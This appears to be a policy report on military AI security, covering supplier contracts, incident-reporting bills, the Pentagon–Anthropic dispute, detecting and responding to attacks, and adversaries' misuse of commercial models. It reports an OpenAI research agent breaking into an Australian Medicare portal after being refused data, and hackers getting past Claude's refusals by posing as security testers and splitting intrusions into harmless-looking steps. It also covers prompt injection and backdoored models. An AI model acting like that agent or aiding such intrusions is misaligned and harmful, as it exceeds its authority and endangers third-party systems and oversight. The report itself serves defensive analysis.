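The supplier of the AI tool must guarantee in its contract that it won't share government data and prompts or use them to train public models. The contract must also let designated officials audit and monitor use of the tool. If the tool is proprietary software, it must also meet the requirements in the Pentagon's Tailoring Guide.

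Each project must also record which models, versions and significant datasets it used to generate or test the software. If investigators later learn that one version of a coding model had a backdoor, they can use these records to find every program it helped to write and check those first. The records matter more because the same instruction directs teams to reuse each other's code across the department, so one bad component could spread widely. A similar record for recognition models would fill much of the gap over stolen weights by showing which systems share a parent model.

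### Two proposals for reporting incidents

No federal programme comprehensively tracks AI incidents. *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft the House Armed Services Committee published in May 2026, would set one up for the Pentagon.

The draft defines an incident by its effect, such as an AI system causing unintended harm, operating outside its approved limits or performing much worse than it should in realistic conditions. If the classifier missed a launcher and a helicopter came under fire, the unit would have to report it even before anyone knew whether the cause was paint, snow or a software fault. The draft also covers exploitable weaknesses, so a successful red-team attack would count as an incident before any opponent tried it.

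A designated official would decide whether the unit, the programme or the whole department should respond. In a department-wide case, the official would require a written repair plan and confirmation that the repairs were in place before units continued using the system. The programme would also need a way to obtain logs, system data and "model information" quickly. The draft doesn't specify what a developer must hand over or what happens if it refuses.

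The law firm Wiley points out in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that the proposal does not make clear who must report, and that its definitions are very broad. Contractors and subcontractors who report in good faith would have some protection, but only against penalties imposed "on the basis of that report alone". A company could still fear that its report would prompt an inspection and lead to the loss of the contract. Wiley suggests that companies may show the government fewer unfinished models as a result. Stronger protection would encourage reporting, but it could also let a careless company escape the consequences by reporting first.

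The House passed its bill, which included the reporting programme, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate on its own version had failed. By November, members of Congress were negotiating a final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The programme isn't law, and the negotiators could still change or drop it.

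The same draft would set the Pentagon a target of deploying new AI systems on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, and it calls for adversarial testing as part of the process. A month-long red-team test would take up the whole period, so officials would have to shorten the test or miss the target.

On 29 September 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a separate bill on large suppliers, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601). It would cover companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A company would also need to have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or to use a model from a company that had. An integrator with a large contract could therefore be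 covered without training any models itself.

These companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, who can reach the model weights and what attacks they have suffered. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the deadlines:

- 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights
- seven days to report a serious weakness or worrying behaviour, counted from the day the company finds that it is material
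- at least every 90 days, a certificate that the information already submitted is still accurate and complete

Copying a large model may take only a few hours, so the 72-hour limit can't stop a theft, but it could give armed forces a warning before an opponent has finished building a white-box attack on the stolen copy. The seven-day limit starts only when the company decides that a weakness is material. A company that takes three weeks to decide could therefore report the weakness 28 days after first noticing it, and by then the integrator may have retrained the unit's classifier again.

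The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is still a proposal. Under it, reports would go mainly from the company to the Pentagon. As described, it wouldn't require the Pentagon to tell a developer when an opponent had found a way to fool its model in the field.

### What the contracts settle and leave open

Until these rules are complete, most duties depend on contracts. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. Vincent lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Martin's report had counted seven. The companies agreed to provide their systems "for lawful operational use".

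The lawful-use clause lets the military use the system for any operational purpose the law allows, so the force decides on particular missions. The clause doesn't determine how soon a company must report a prompt injection that works on its model, whether testers may examine the weights, or who pays when an update makes the model easier to fool. Other clauses may cover these points.

Model updates are especially hard to cover in a contract. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) asks whether retraining a model after the award counts as ordinary maintenance, a change outside the contract or an event that affects rights in the data. The answer affects security. If retraining is maintenance, the supplier may be able to install a new version without asking, even though all earlier tests were run on the old one. If it is a change to the contract, an urgent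 repair may have to wait for paperwork. A contract could avoid both problems by letting the supplier deliver a repair at once and letting the force decide when to switch over, after it has rerun its saved attacks.

Under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the US government, a supplier may already be liable if it overstates a model's accuracy or implies that it validated the model in conditions where it never tested it. A supplier takes this risk if it advertises a classifier as "proven against adversarial patterns" based only on digital tests. The act gives a buyer much less help when the supplier made no claim about attacks.

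The Pentagon can write detailed contract terms for AI, as it did in October 2026 when it issued templates to enforce the administration's rules on "unbiased" language models. Contractors may have to supply model documentation and information about training, evaluations and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. They would have 15 business days to answer a notice about an output that seems to break the rules. The templates concern truthfulness and political neutrality, but a buyer could use much of the same documentation to prepare a red-team test. The response deadline would be far too long for a security failure such as an assistant leaking files.

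According to one of the Pentagon's AI contract templates, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), the information a contractor can provide depends on its relationship with the model's developer. An integrator that rents a model on standard commercial terms may have only the developer's public documents to show the Pentagon.

### The dispute with Anthropic

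The best-known conflict over these contracts is about who decides what the model may be used for. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Talks collapsed in early 2026, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation bars Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain.

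The Pentagon argues that it can't build operations around a model that may refuse to work. Freedom Bunker's repost *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His description of the terms is broader than the two restrictions that the talks broke down over. In court, the government warned that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

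According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), Anthropic says that the Pentagon punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety, did not follow proper procedure first, and stretched a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers. Anthropic also warns in its petition that other US companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026).

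In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations of Anthropic, finding that it was unlawful retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. The outcomes differed, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), because the law in the California case requires a bad motive on the supplier's part and the D.C. Circuit majority held that the other law doesn't. For the majority, it was enough that the model could prove unreliable. The government had shown that Claude refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation. The dissenting judge thought that both laws required malice.

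Part of the majority's reasoning could apply to any developer. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Every developer trains its models, and most offer updates. Updates also let a developer repair a model after an attack, so a force that blocked them all would lose those repairs. Testing and approving each update would let the force limit the developer's power and still receive repairs.

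MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials have asked the full court to reconsider. They argue that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. The case was about limits on use, but in a language model these can be hard to separate from defences against attack. Training that makes a model refuse a suspicious command may also make it refuse a legitimate one. A contract could therefore set targets for both how often attacks succeed and how often the model wrongly refuses the force's own tasks. Otherwise the supplier can improve one figure by letting the other get worse.

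Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and the exclusion remains in force for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, based on three earlier cases in which it reversed similar pro-government rulings.

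### How Britain and NATO divide the work

Britain's main military rule on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, mainly covers the armed forces. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024. It sets requirements for AI throughout a system's life, and defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for how they use it. Outsiders therefore have a named person to ask, which the US sections on AI security don't provide. But JSP 936 is an internal directive, so a supplier has to follow it only if the contract says so.

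The NCSC's guidance puts more of the burden on providers. Its *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, issued with US and other partners in November 2023, argue that providers should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users often lack the visibility and expertise to understand or fix the risks in an AI component. A voluntary government code from January 2025 is more detailed and gives separate tasks to developers, to the organisations that operate a system and to those that control its data.

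Together, the British documents come closer than the US act to dividing duties by layer, but most of the supplier's duties are voluntary. The US approach is slower but could end up stronger, because a company that breaks a procurement rule can lose its contract. A British buyer can make the relevant NCSC recommendations binding by copying them into the contract.

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI, including clear human responsibility, traceability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The alliance's revised strategy of July 2024 adds a plan for shared testing. These documents guide the members but don't place contractual duties on developers, and each country buys most of its equipment under its own rules.

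Weaknesses may also go unreported when several countries share a system. NATO's military command, for example, bought a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. If one member discovers a pattern that fools a shared recognition model, the other members and the developer need to know. But that member may prefer to keep quiet, to protect its source or to use the same pattern against an opponent. Members would have to agree in advance what they will share, since they are unlikely to settle it during a crisis.

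### Who should pay when an attack succeeds

Economists who study liability often recommend placing it on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In a hypothetical example, hidden instructions in documents make an AI assistant leak information, costing a force $10 million a year. For $200,000, the integrator can remove the assistant's ability to send files, which would cut the annual loss by 90%, to $1 million. The developer can halve the remaining loss by spending $3 million on training.

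The integrator should clearly act first. After that, the developer's training would save this customer only $500,000 a year, so nobody would pay $3 million for it under this one contract. But if 20 customers each saved $500,000, the total would be

20 × $500,000 = $10 million a year

The training is then well worth doing. A contract with a single customer tends to undervalue work on the shared model, which is a good reason for common rules like those section 1513 is meant to produce.

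The example also shows why the developer shouldn't carry all the liability. If the developer had to pay for every leak, the integrator would have less reason to remove a dangerous permission. Dividing liability by layer avoids this, but someone has to find out which layer failed. That may be impossible if the integrator kept no logs or the developer has deleted the old version. A contract could make a party that fails to keep its records bear the cost.

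US law gives some military suppliers a defence against claims over design defects. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose known dangers. It is unclear how courts would apply the test to a commercial language model, because the government may never have specified its design.

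A commander who orders an attack is responsible for that decision under the law of armed conflict, whoever trained the software. A contract can make the developer pay for a faulty model, but it can't transfer the commander's responsibility for an unlawful strike. The Pentagon can fairly argue that it should choose among lawful uses, since it will answer for them. Anthropic can reply that a company is also responsible for what it agrees to supply. Both arguments can be right, so the question of responsibility doesn't settle their dispute.

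The commander's responsibility does not excuse a developer that conceals a known weakness. A commander must know where the classifier fails to judge whether to rely on it. If the developer won't provide that information and the force can't test for it, the commander should keep the classifier out of decisions about the use of force.

### Trade secrets and the need to inspect

Developers have good reasons to keep their weights and training methods private. Competitors could copy them, and every extra copy is another that thieves could steal. An armed force that demanded the weights of every model it bought would become a very attractive target for theft.

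Most inspections need less than that. To measure how often an injection works, testers need to run many queries on the exact version the force uses. To find out whether a painted pattern exploits the model, they may need its gradients, but they can compute these on the developer's machines under supervision and take away only the results. To check for poisoned data, they need records of where the data came from and the right to examine samples. The developer could show these to a few cleared inspectors without giving the force a copy.

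Under this arrangement, the developer controls the machines and could present a different version of the model from the one in service. Comparing cryptographic hashes of the two files would reveal the switch, but only if the force can read the deployed file. If the developer hosts the model itself, the force has to trust the developer's word or rely on an outside auditor.

### Small firms

Complying with security rules often costs about the same whatever the size of the contract. If a company spends $400,000 on paperwork, tests and secure computers, that is 0.4% of a $100 million contract but 20% of a $2 million one. The National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026) describes a wave of new proposals that would add to the burden, including one that would make companies with defence contracts above $5 million report on foreign ownership and influence. Small firms may decide that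 defence work isn't worth it, which would leave the armed forces with fewer suppliers.

Exempting small companies would be risky. An opponent who can't break into a large developer may try the ten-person company that labels its images. The Banks–Gillibrand bill's $100 million threshold would exclude many such companies. It makes more sense to base a company's duties on what it has access to. A labelling firm needs vetted staff and a second person to check its labels, but it doesn't need the protection for model weights that a large developer does. Section 1513 allows this because it requires the Pentagon to tailor the rules to each company's task.

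The government could also cover some of the cost. The House draft would list test facilities across the country that contractors could use, and let the Pentagon set up regional test centres. Experts could then attack a small firm's classifier without the firm having to build its own test range.

### Dependence on suppliers

A force that can't do without one supplier has little leverage to demand inspections, repairs or lower prices. It may also lose the system for reasons unrelated to its performance. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs agencies to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with administration policy, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A company can also withdraw, fail or change its terms.

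Six months after the designation, the Pentagon had still not finished replacing Anthropic's models on classified systems. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military also used Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran after the talks collapsed. The former officials add that the government could lose access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, if it excludes the company.

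Keeping a second supplier ready reduces this dependence, but the force must pay for two sets of tests and keep track of two sets of updates. The two products should also be built on different parent models. For an assistant that drafts staff papers, going a few days without service may be better than paying for a permanent spare. The helicopter unit can't wait that long, so it would need either a second classifier already tested on the unit's own footage or enough analysts to watch the valley without a classifier.

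## Recognising an attack in operations and responding to it

When the helicopter unit's classifier misses a launcher, the cause may be paint, fog, mud on the lens or last month's retraining. The unit has to decide what to do long before anyone can establish the cause.

### Why an attack can pass for an ordinary error

Machine-learning models make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them, so a wrong answer alone is not evidence of an attack. A competent attacker also aims for a wrong answer that people will believe, such as "lorry" on a road that lorries use, and may wait for bad weather, when the crew expects errors.

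A case from spring 2026 shows how hard it is to tell from an error what caused it. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the claim was false.

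According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays the CNN story, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard intelligence report format, which commanders are used to treating as reliable. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation.

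The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

Nobody has reported hostile manipulation, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* attributes the error to a hallucination, an answer the model made up. But an opponent could have produced the same report by planting a false cargo description in a publicly available source. To tell the two apart, investigators would need the analyst's exact question, the documents the chatbot retrieved and the model version. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before. When innocent errors are frequent, staff learn to treat any new error as routine, which makes an attack easier to miss.

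### How much an alarm proves

Some software tries to tell attacks from ordinary errors, but its alarms are easy to misread. Suppose a force records 10,000 anomalies, meaning outputs or events that look wrong for some reason, and that 1 in 100 comes from an attack. A detector examines each anomaly. It raises an alarm for 90% of the attacks and, wrongly, for 5% of the ordinary errors. The numbers of alarms are

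attacks: 100 × 0.90 = 90

ordinary errors: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

and the chance that an alarm means an attack is

90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

About 17 in 20 alarms are false, even though the detector sounds accurate, because ordinary errors outnumber attacks by 99 to 1. Flagging even a small share of those errors produces more alarms than flagging nearly all the attacks.

The detector is better at ruling out attacks. It raises no alarm for 10 attacks and 9,405 ordinary errors, so an anomaly that doesn't trigger it has about a 0.1% chance of being an attack. This figure doesn't cover a hidden launcher that went unnoticed, because the detector examines only what a person or system has already recorded as odd.

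Both of the detector's results depend on guesses. No reliable public figure exists for the share of military AI errors that attacks cause. Zhang and colleagues' doubts about painted patterns suggest that these cause a small share of errors, but they don't suggest the same for prompt injection. The 90% catch rate would come from tests on known attacks. If an opponent changed its methods so that the detector caught only 20%, about 4% of alarms would be caused by attacks, and 80 of the 100 attacks would pass as ordinary errors.

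A 15% chance that an alarm signals a real attack can still justify a quick precaution, though it is far too low to justify accusing another state. If an analyst needs half an hour to check the original footage after each alarm, checking all 585 alarms takes about 290 hours and finds 90 attacks, or a little over three hours per attack.

### Evidence that raises the figure

Odds make it easier to see what further evidence adds. Before the alarm, the odds of an attack are 1 to 99. An alarm is 18 times as likely after an attack as after an ordinary error (0.90 ÷ 0.05), so it raises the odds to 18 to 99, which is the same 15% probability. Each further piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds again.

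Suppose a thermal camera's reading contradicts the colour camera's in 60% of attacks and 10% of ordinary errors. A contradiction then multiplies the odds of an attack by 6, to 108:99, or a 52% chance. Heavy rain can degrade both cameras at once, so a contradiction in a storm is weaker evidence of an attack.

Preserved logs help staff to rule out innocent causes. If records of weather, maintenance and software updates explain 395 of the 495 false alarms, 100 false alarms and the 90 attacks remain unexplained, so 47% of unexplained alarms are attacks. Staff can mistakenly attribute a real attack to an innocent cause, especially if the attacker chose a foggy day so that they would blame the weather.

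Intelligence reporting changes the starting odds that an anomaly is an attack. If analysts learn that the opponent has begun to paint its launchers, they might raise their estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. An alarm would then mean an attack 67% of the time, or 92% if the thermal camera also gave a contradictory reading. The cyber defender who watches the alarms may not be cleared to see that intelligence, so the unit needs someone who can see both.

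The developer may have evidence that the force lacks in its telemetry, the records its servers keep of how people use the model. An account that submitted thousands of slightly altered pictures of a launcher last month would suggest that somebody was practising an attack. If every customer began to see the same error on the day of an update, the update would be the more likely cause, but someone would still have to check it for tampering. A closed military network normally sends the developer no telemetry, so the force has to keep equivalent records itself and decide which it can share.

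### A breach that the developer found first

OpenAI's records revealed an intrusion that the Australian government had not noticed in one of its systems, a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

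The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body. Then, without an account or password, it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

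| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
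| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

Nobody has reported that an outsider manipulated the agent. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had decided to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it some information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He called the impact relatively minor.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs, which it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Without that more conspicuous incident, the breach might have gone undetected for longer.

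A server log can show that an outsider ran unauthorised commands, but only the developer's record of the task would reveal that the outsider was a company's research agent looking for a statistic. A hostile intelligence service could have sent the same commands, so a military defender who judged intent from them alone might blame a state for a company's mistake or dismiss a state's attack as an agent's error.

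### The response, in order

The steps below suit both an attack and an ordinary fault, so the unit can begin before it knows which one it has.

1. **Limit the system's authority.** The helicopter unit stops treating "no launcher" as grounds for a flight. If the system is an agent, an administrator withdraws its permission to send files or change the network. This takes minutes, and the unit can reverse it if the alarm proves false.
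2. **Switch to the fallback.** Analysts watch all the footage, or the unit postpones flights it can't check. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a 2026 study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, recommends secondary systems that staff have rehearsed, in preference to a digital copy of every procedure.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff save the original sensor data, the output, the exact model version, its settings and the logs. For a language model they also need the full prompt and every document that it retrieved. They also record a cryptographic hash of each file.
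4. **Tell the developer and allies.** The unit sends the developer what it needs to reproduce the failure, after removing secrets, and warns allies who use the same or a related model. It reports what it saw separately from what it suspects. Legal and contractual deadlines set only the latest time for reporting.
5. **Retest before return.** The integrator reruns the original failure, the saved attacks and new variations on the repaired system. The commander then restores the system's authority in stages.

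Steps one and three can conflict. Switching off a suspect agent's machine is the quickest way to stop the agent, but it erases anything held only in working memory. Cutting the agent's connections and withdrawing its credentials usually stops the harm and leaves the evidence intact. If the agent is deleting records, the administrator should switch off the machine anyway and accept the loss. Crews need to agree on this in advance so that they don't have to debate it during an incident.

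A restart or an automatic update can destroy evidence of an attack. If the integrator responds to a missed launcher by retraining the classifier overnight and overwriting the old version, the new version may recognise the launcher, but nobody can establish whether paint exploited a weakness in the old one. A warning to allies would then have little evidence to support it. If the launcher entered the retraining data with the wrong label, the retraining could even complete a poisoning attack.

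The fourth step needs a named contact with a working telephone number on each side. OpenAI sent its warning to an Australian inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours until a daily check. The agency took four more days to confirm the vulnerability. That delay was tolerable for a health statistics portal, but a unit planning to fly the next morning would have flown before anyone read the warning.

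In the final step, the developer should say what it changed and what it thinks the cause was. If the drone passes a painted launcher 60 times in varied conditions and the repaired classifier finds it every time, the rule of three still allows a miss rate of up to 5% for that pattern. The unit could accept this for a fortnight while analysts keep watching the footage. Sometimes a repair isn't worth attempting. The Australian minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected platform, which would remove the need to defend a dated system.

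### What operators need to practise

A force can fall back on manual work only if it still has people who can do it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people for it. A force that replaces its remaining specialists with software will have trouble verifying its intelligence, because checking a target by hand takes the same skills as finding one.

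Units should regularly do part of their normal work without the AI and measure how much slower and less accurate they become. If analysts can cover only two of a valley's five roads by hand, the commander learns before an attack that the manual fallback supports fewer flights.

Analysts also need to practise tracing claims to their sources. In the Chinese ship case, someone could have checked the chatbot's conclusion against the cargo manifest before the aircraft took off. Officials told CNN that there is no single standard for checking AI-produced information, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Until there is one, a unit can require analysts to disclose any use of AI on a report's first page and link each important claim to the original item. Exercises should include a false report that arrives after an operation has started, so that officers practise halting an operation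 when doing so is expensive and embarrassing.

Drills work best when they contain both correct and incorrect outputs. Suppose trainers give an operator 20 classifications and have falsified four of them. An operator who accepts everything misses all four, while one who rejects everything catches them but also discards 16 correct answers. Trainers who scored only the falsified items would give the second operator full marks.

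Over-trust helps an attacker because one corrupted output then passes through several people unchallenged. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that an intelligence analyst might hesitate to question an AI that colleagues thought all-knowing, and the group might then settle on the AI's conclusion. Time pressure makes this worse. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that a recommendation whose reasoning nobody can inspect can also bias a decision-maker towards acting.

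Blanket distrust also helps the attacker. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). In the invented figures for the helicopter unit, four flights a month passed an unseen launcher without the classifier and one did with it. An opponent who frightens the unit into abandoning the classifier, by fooling it once or perhaps just by spreading a rumour, exposes three more flights a month without painting another launcher.

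Trust should therefore depend on the task and the available checks. After a suspected attack on launcher recognition, the unit might stop using the classifier to clear routes but keep it as a second check on the analysts. Operators also need to be able to report an odd output without being blamed if it turns out to be harmless, as most reported outputs will on the figures above.

### How a suspected attack could escalate

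The same uncertainty is more dangerous between states, because a government that mistakes a fault for an attack may retaliate against someone who did nothing. Two 2026 studies used scenarios to examine this danger.

In a study published on 29 September for the British foreign ministry, RAND Europe concluded from five scenarios that vulnerable AI undermines the credibility of British defence with both opponents and allies. RAND included perceived vulnerability, so a force could lose credibility over a weakness it doesn't have. This gives governments a motive to hide incidents, which would work against one of the study's main recommendations, that allies share information about attacks and new techniques.

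The study warned that a fragile model's malfunctions are hard to tell from deliberate attacks, which can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. Attribution is harder still because non-state groups with access to the same tools are also possible suspects.

The most serious finding is that an attack on command, control and communications systems that carry both conventional and nuclear orders could make the victim fear that the opponent is preparing a nuclear strike. For example, an opponent might intend only to blind some drones when it disrupts AI that manages traffic on a satellite network, but the same network might also carry nuclear warnings. SIPRI's 2025 paper also concluded that AI outside nuclear weapon systems can influence nuclear escalation, partly by leaving leaders less time to decide.

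The Atlantic Council study drew on interviews, a survey of technical trends, an off-the-record workshop in Washington, and three scenarios with a baseline for comparison. In one scenario, good cyber security and reliable power keep the risks manageable, although hostile acts short of war increase. In another, which the study considers less likely but more dangerous, states come to accept the use of nuclear weapons to disable AI with an electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics. In the third, leaders believe the hype about AI and race for advantages that don't exist.

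Workshop participants also ranked possible responses to an imagined mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered a nuclear electromagnetic pulse highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO.

The study's central claim is that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, although the consequences grow as forces come to depend on it. This is convincing for stolen weights, cut cables and misled staff, and the study identifies people as the most vulnerable element. It is less convincing for evasion, which needs no intrusion, and for prompt injection, which developers may never be able to fix completely. But armies have deceived sensors and people for centuries, so the disagreement is partly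 about how broadly to define a kind of vulnerability.

RAND and the Atlantic Council differ more clearly on what drives escalation. The Atlantic Council expects escalation to depend on targets, physical damage and casualties, whether or not AI is involved. RAND wants governments to treat attacks on AI as a risk to strategic stability in their own right, because uncertainty about the cause of a malfunction could itself cause a crisis. They are closer on attribution, since the Atlantic Council also found that complex AI makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from system failure.

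Their scenarios also differed. A mass of drones over the Baltic would obviously be an attack, so the workshop's ranking offers little guidance to a government that suspects someone has tampered with its intelligence software.

Scenarios can reveal a route to disaster that planners had overlooked, such as a shared satellite network, and can show that two ministries expect each other to make the same telephone call. They can't show how likely these events are, because workshop participants know their choices have no consequences, and a different group might rank the responses differently. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship is only one case, but it is better evidence that a false AI-assisted report can bring armed forces close to a confrontation, because officers actually sent aircraft. It also supports both studies, since the error started an operation without an attacker or any damage,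 but the danger of war came from what boarding the ship would have done.

A government that wants to respond to a suspected attack needs to establish who did it as well as whether it happened. Suppose the combined evidence from the detector, the thermal camera and intelligence gives a 92% chance of an attack, and analysts are 70% sure which state would be behind it. The chance that this state attacked is then

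0.92 × 0.70 ≈ 64%

which leaves more than one chance in three of punishing the wrong party or nobody's deliberate act. Limiting the system's authority makes sense at much lower odds, because a mistake costs a few delayed flights. For the harder decision, RAND recommends that governments agree on red lines, response options and channels to their opponents before a crisis. A call on such a channel won't settle the question, since a guilty state can lie. It can give an innocent one the chance to explain, and give the technical staff time to examine the logs.

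## Facing an opponent's AI: misuse of commercial models, countermeasures and the law

Some opponents rent AI from the same companies that supply the Pentagon. The developer may then see an operation before any government does, and it can close the account. It can't cut off an opponent that runs AI on its own machines, so armed forces have to deceive or disable that AI themselves, within the law of armed conflict.

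### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

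Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The hackers got round this by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Their software also divided each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a server or trying a password, which looked legitimate on their own. The software kept track of the whole operation and passed the jobs to several copies of the model.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours to find a flaw in a server, write code to exploit it and break in, while a person spent two to ten minutes checking its findings. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. At ten minutes of checking for every four hours of the model's work, one person could in theory supervise 24 intrusions at once.

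The hackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so the model gave them speed and labour more than new techniques. They also had to check its output, which included passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries.

Nearly everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which published no technical evidence that outsiders could check, such as the addresses of the hackers' servers. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* calls the campaign an escalation, but it relies on Anthropic's account. Because Anthropic could see what the hackers typed, its account is good evidence of how they used Claude, but weaker evidence of which government they worked for.

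### Later attacks, and the search for US forces

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) gives two more examples, both from industry reporting. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices, helped by weak passwords and the lack of a second login check. In June, investigators found that attackers had built a laboratory for malicious software. Its AI agents looked for new techniques in security research, tried them against different security products and reported which worked.

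Ordinary precautions would have stopped much of the February attack. The June laboratory is more worrying for defenders who rely on recognising known malicious software. A Russian espionage group has already used a similar method in live operations, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). When a security product recognised the group's software, AI agents rewrote the software until the product no longer recognised it.

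The same group stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. An opponent with such a kit could test adversarial patterns on a system very close to the real one without flying a drone.

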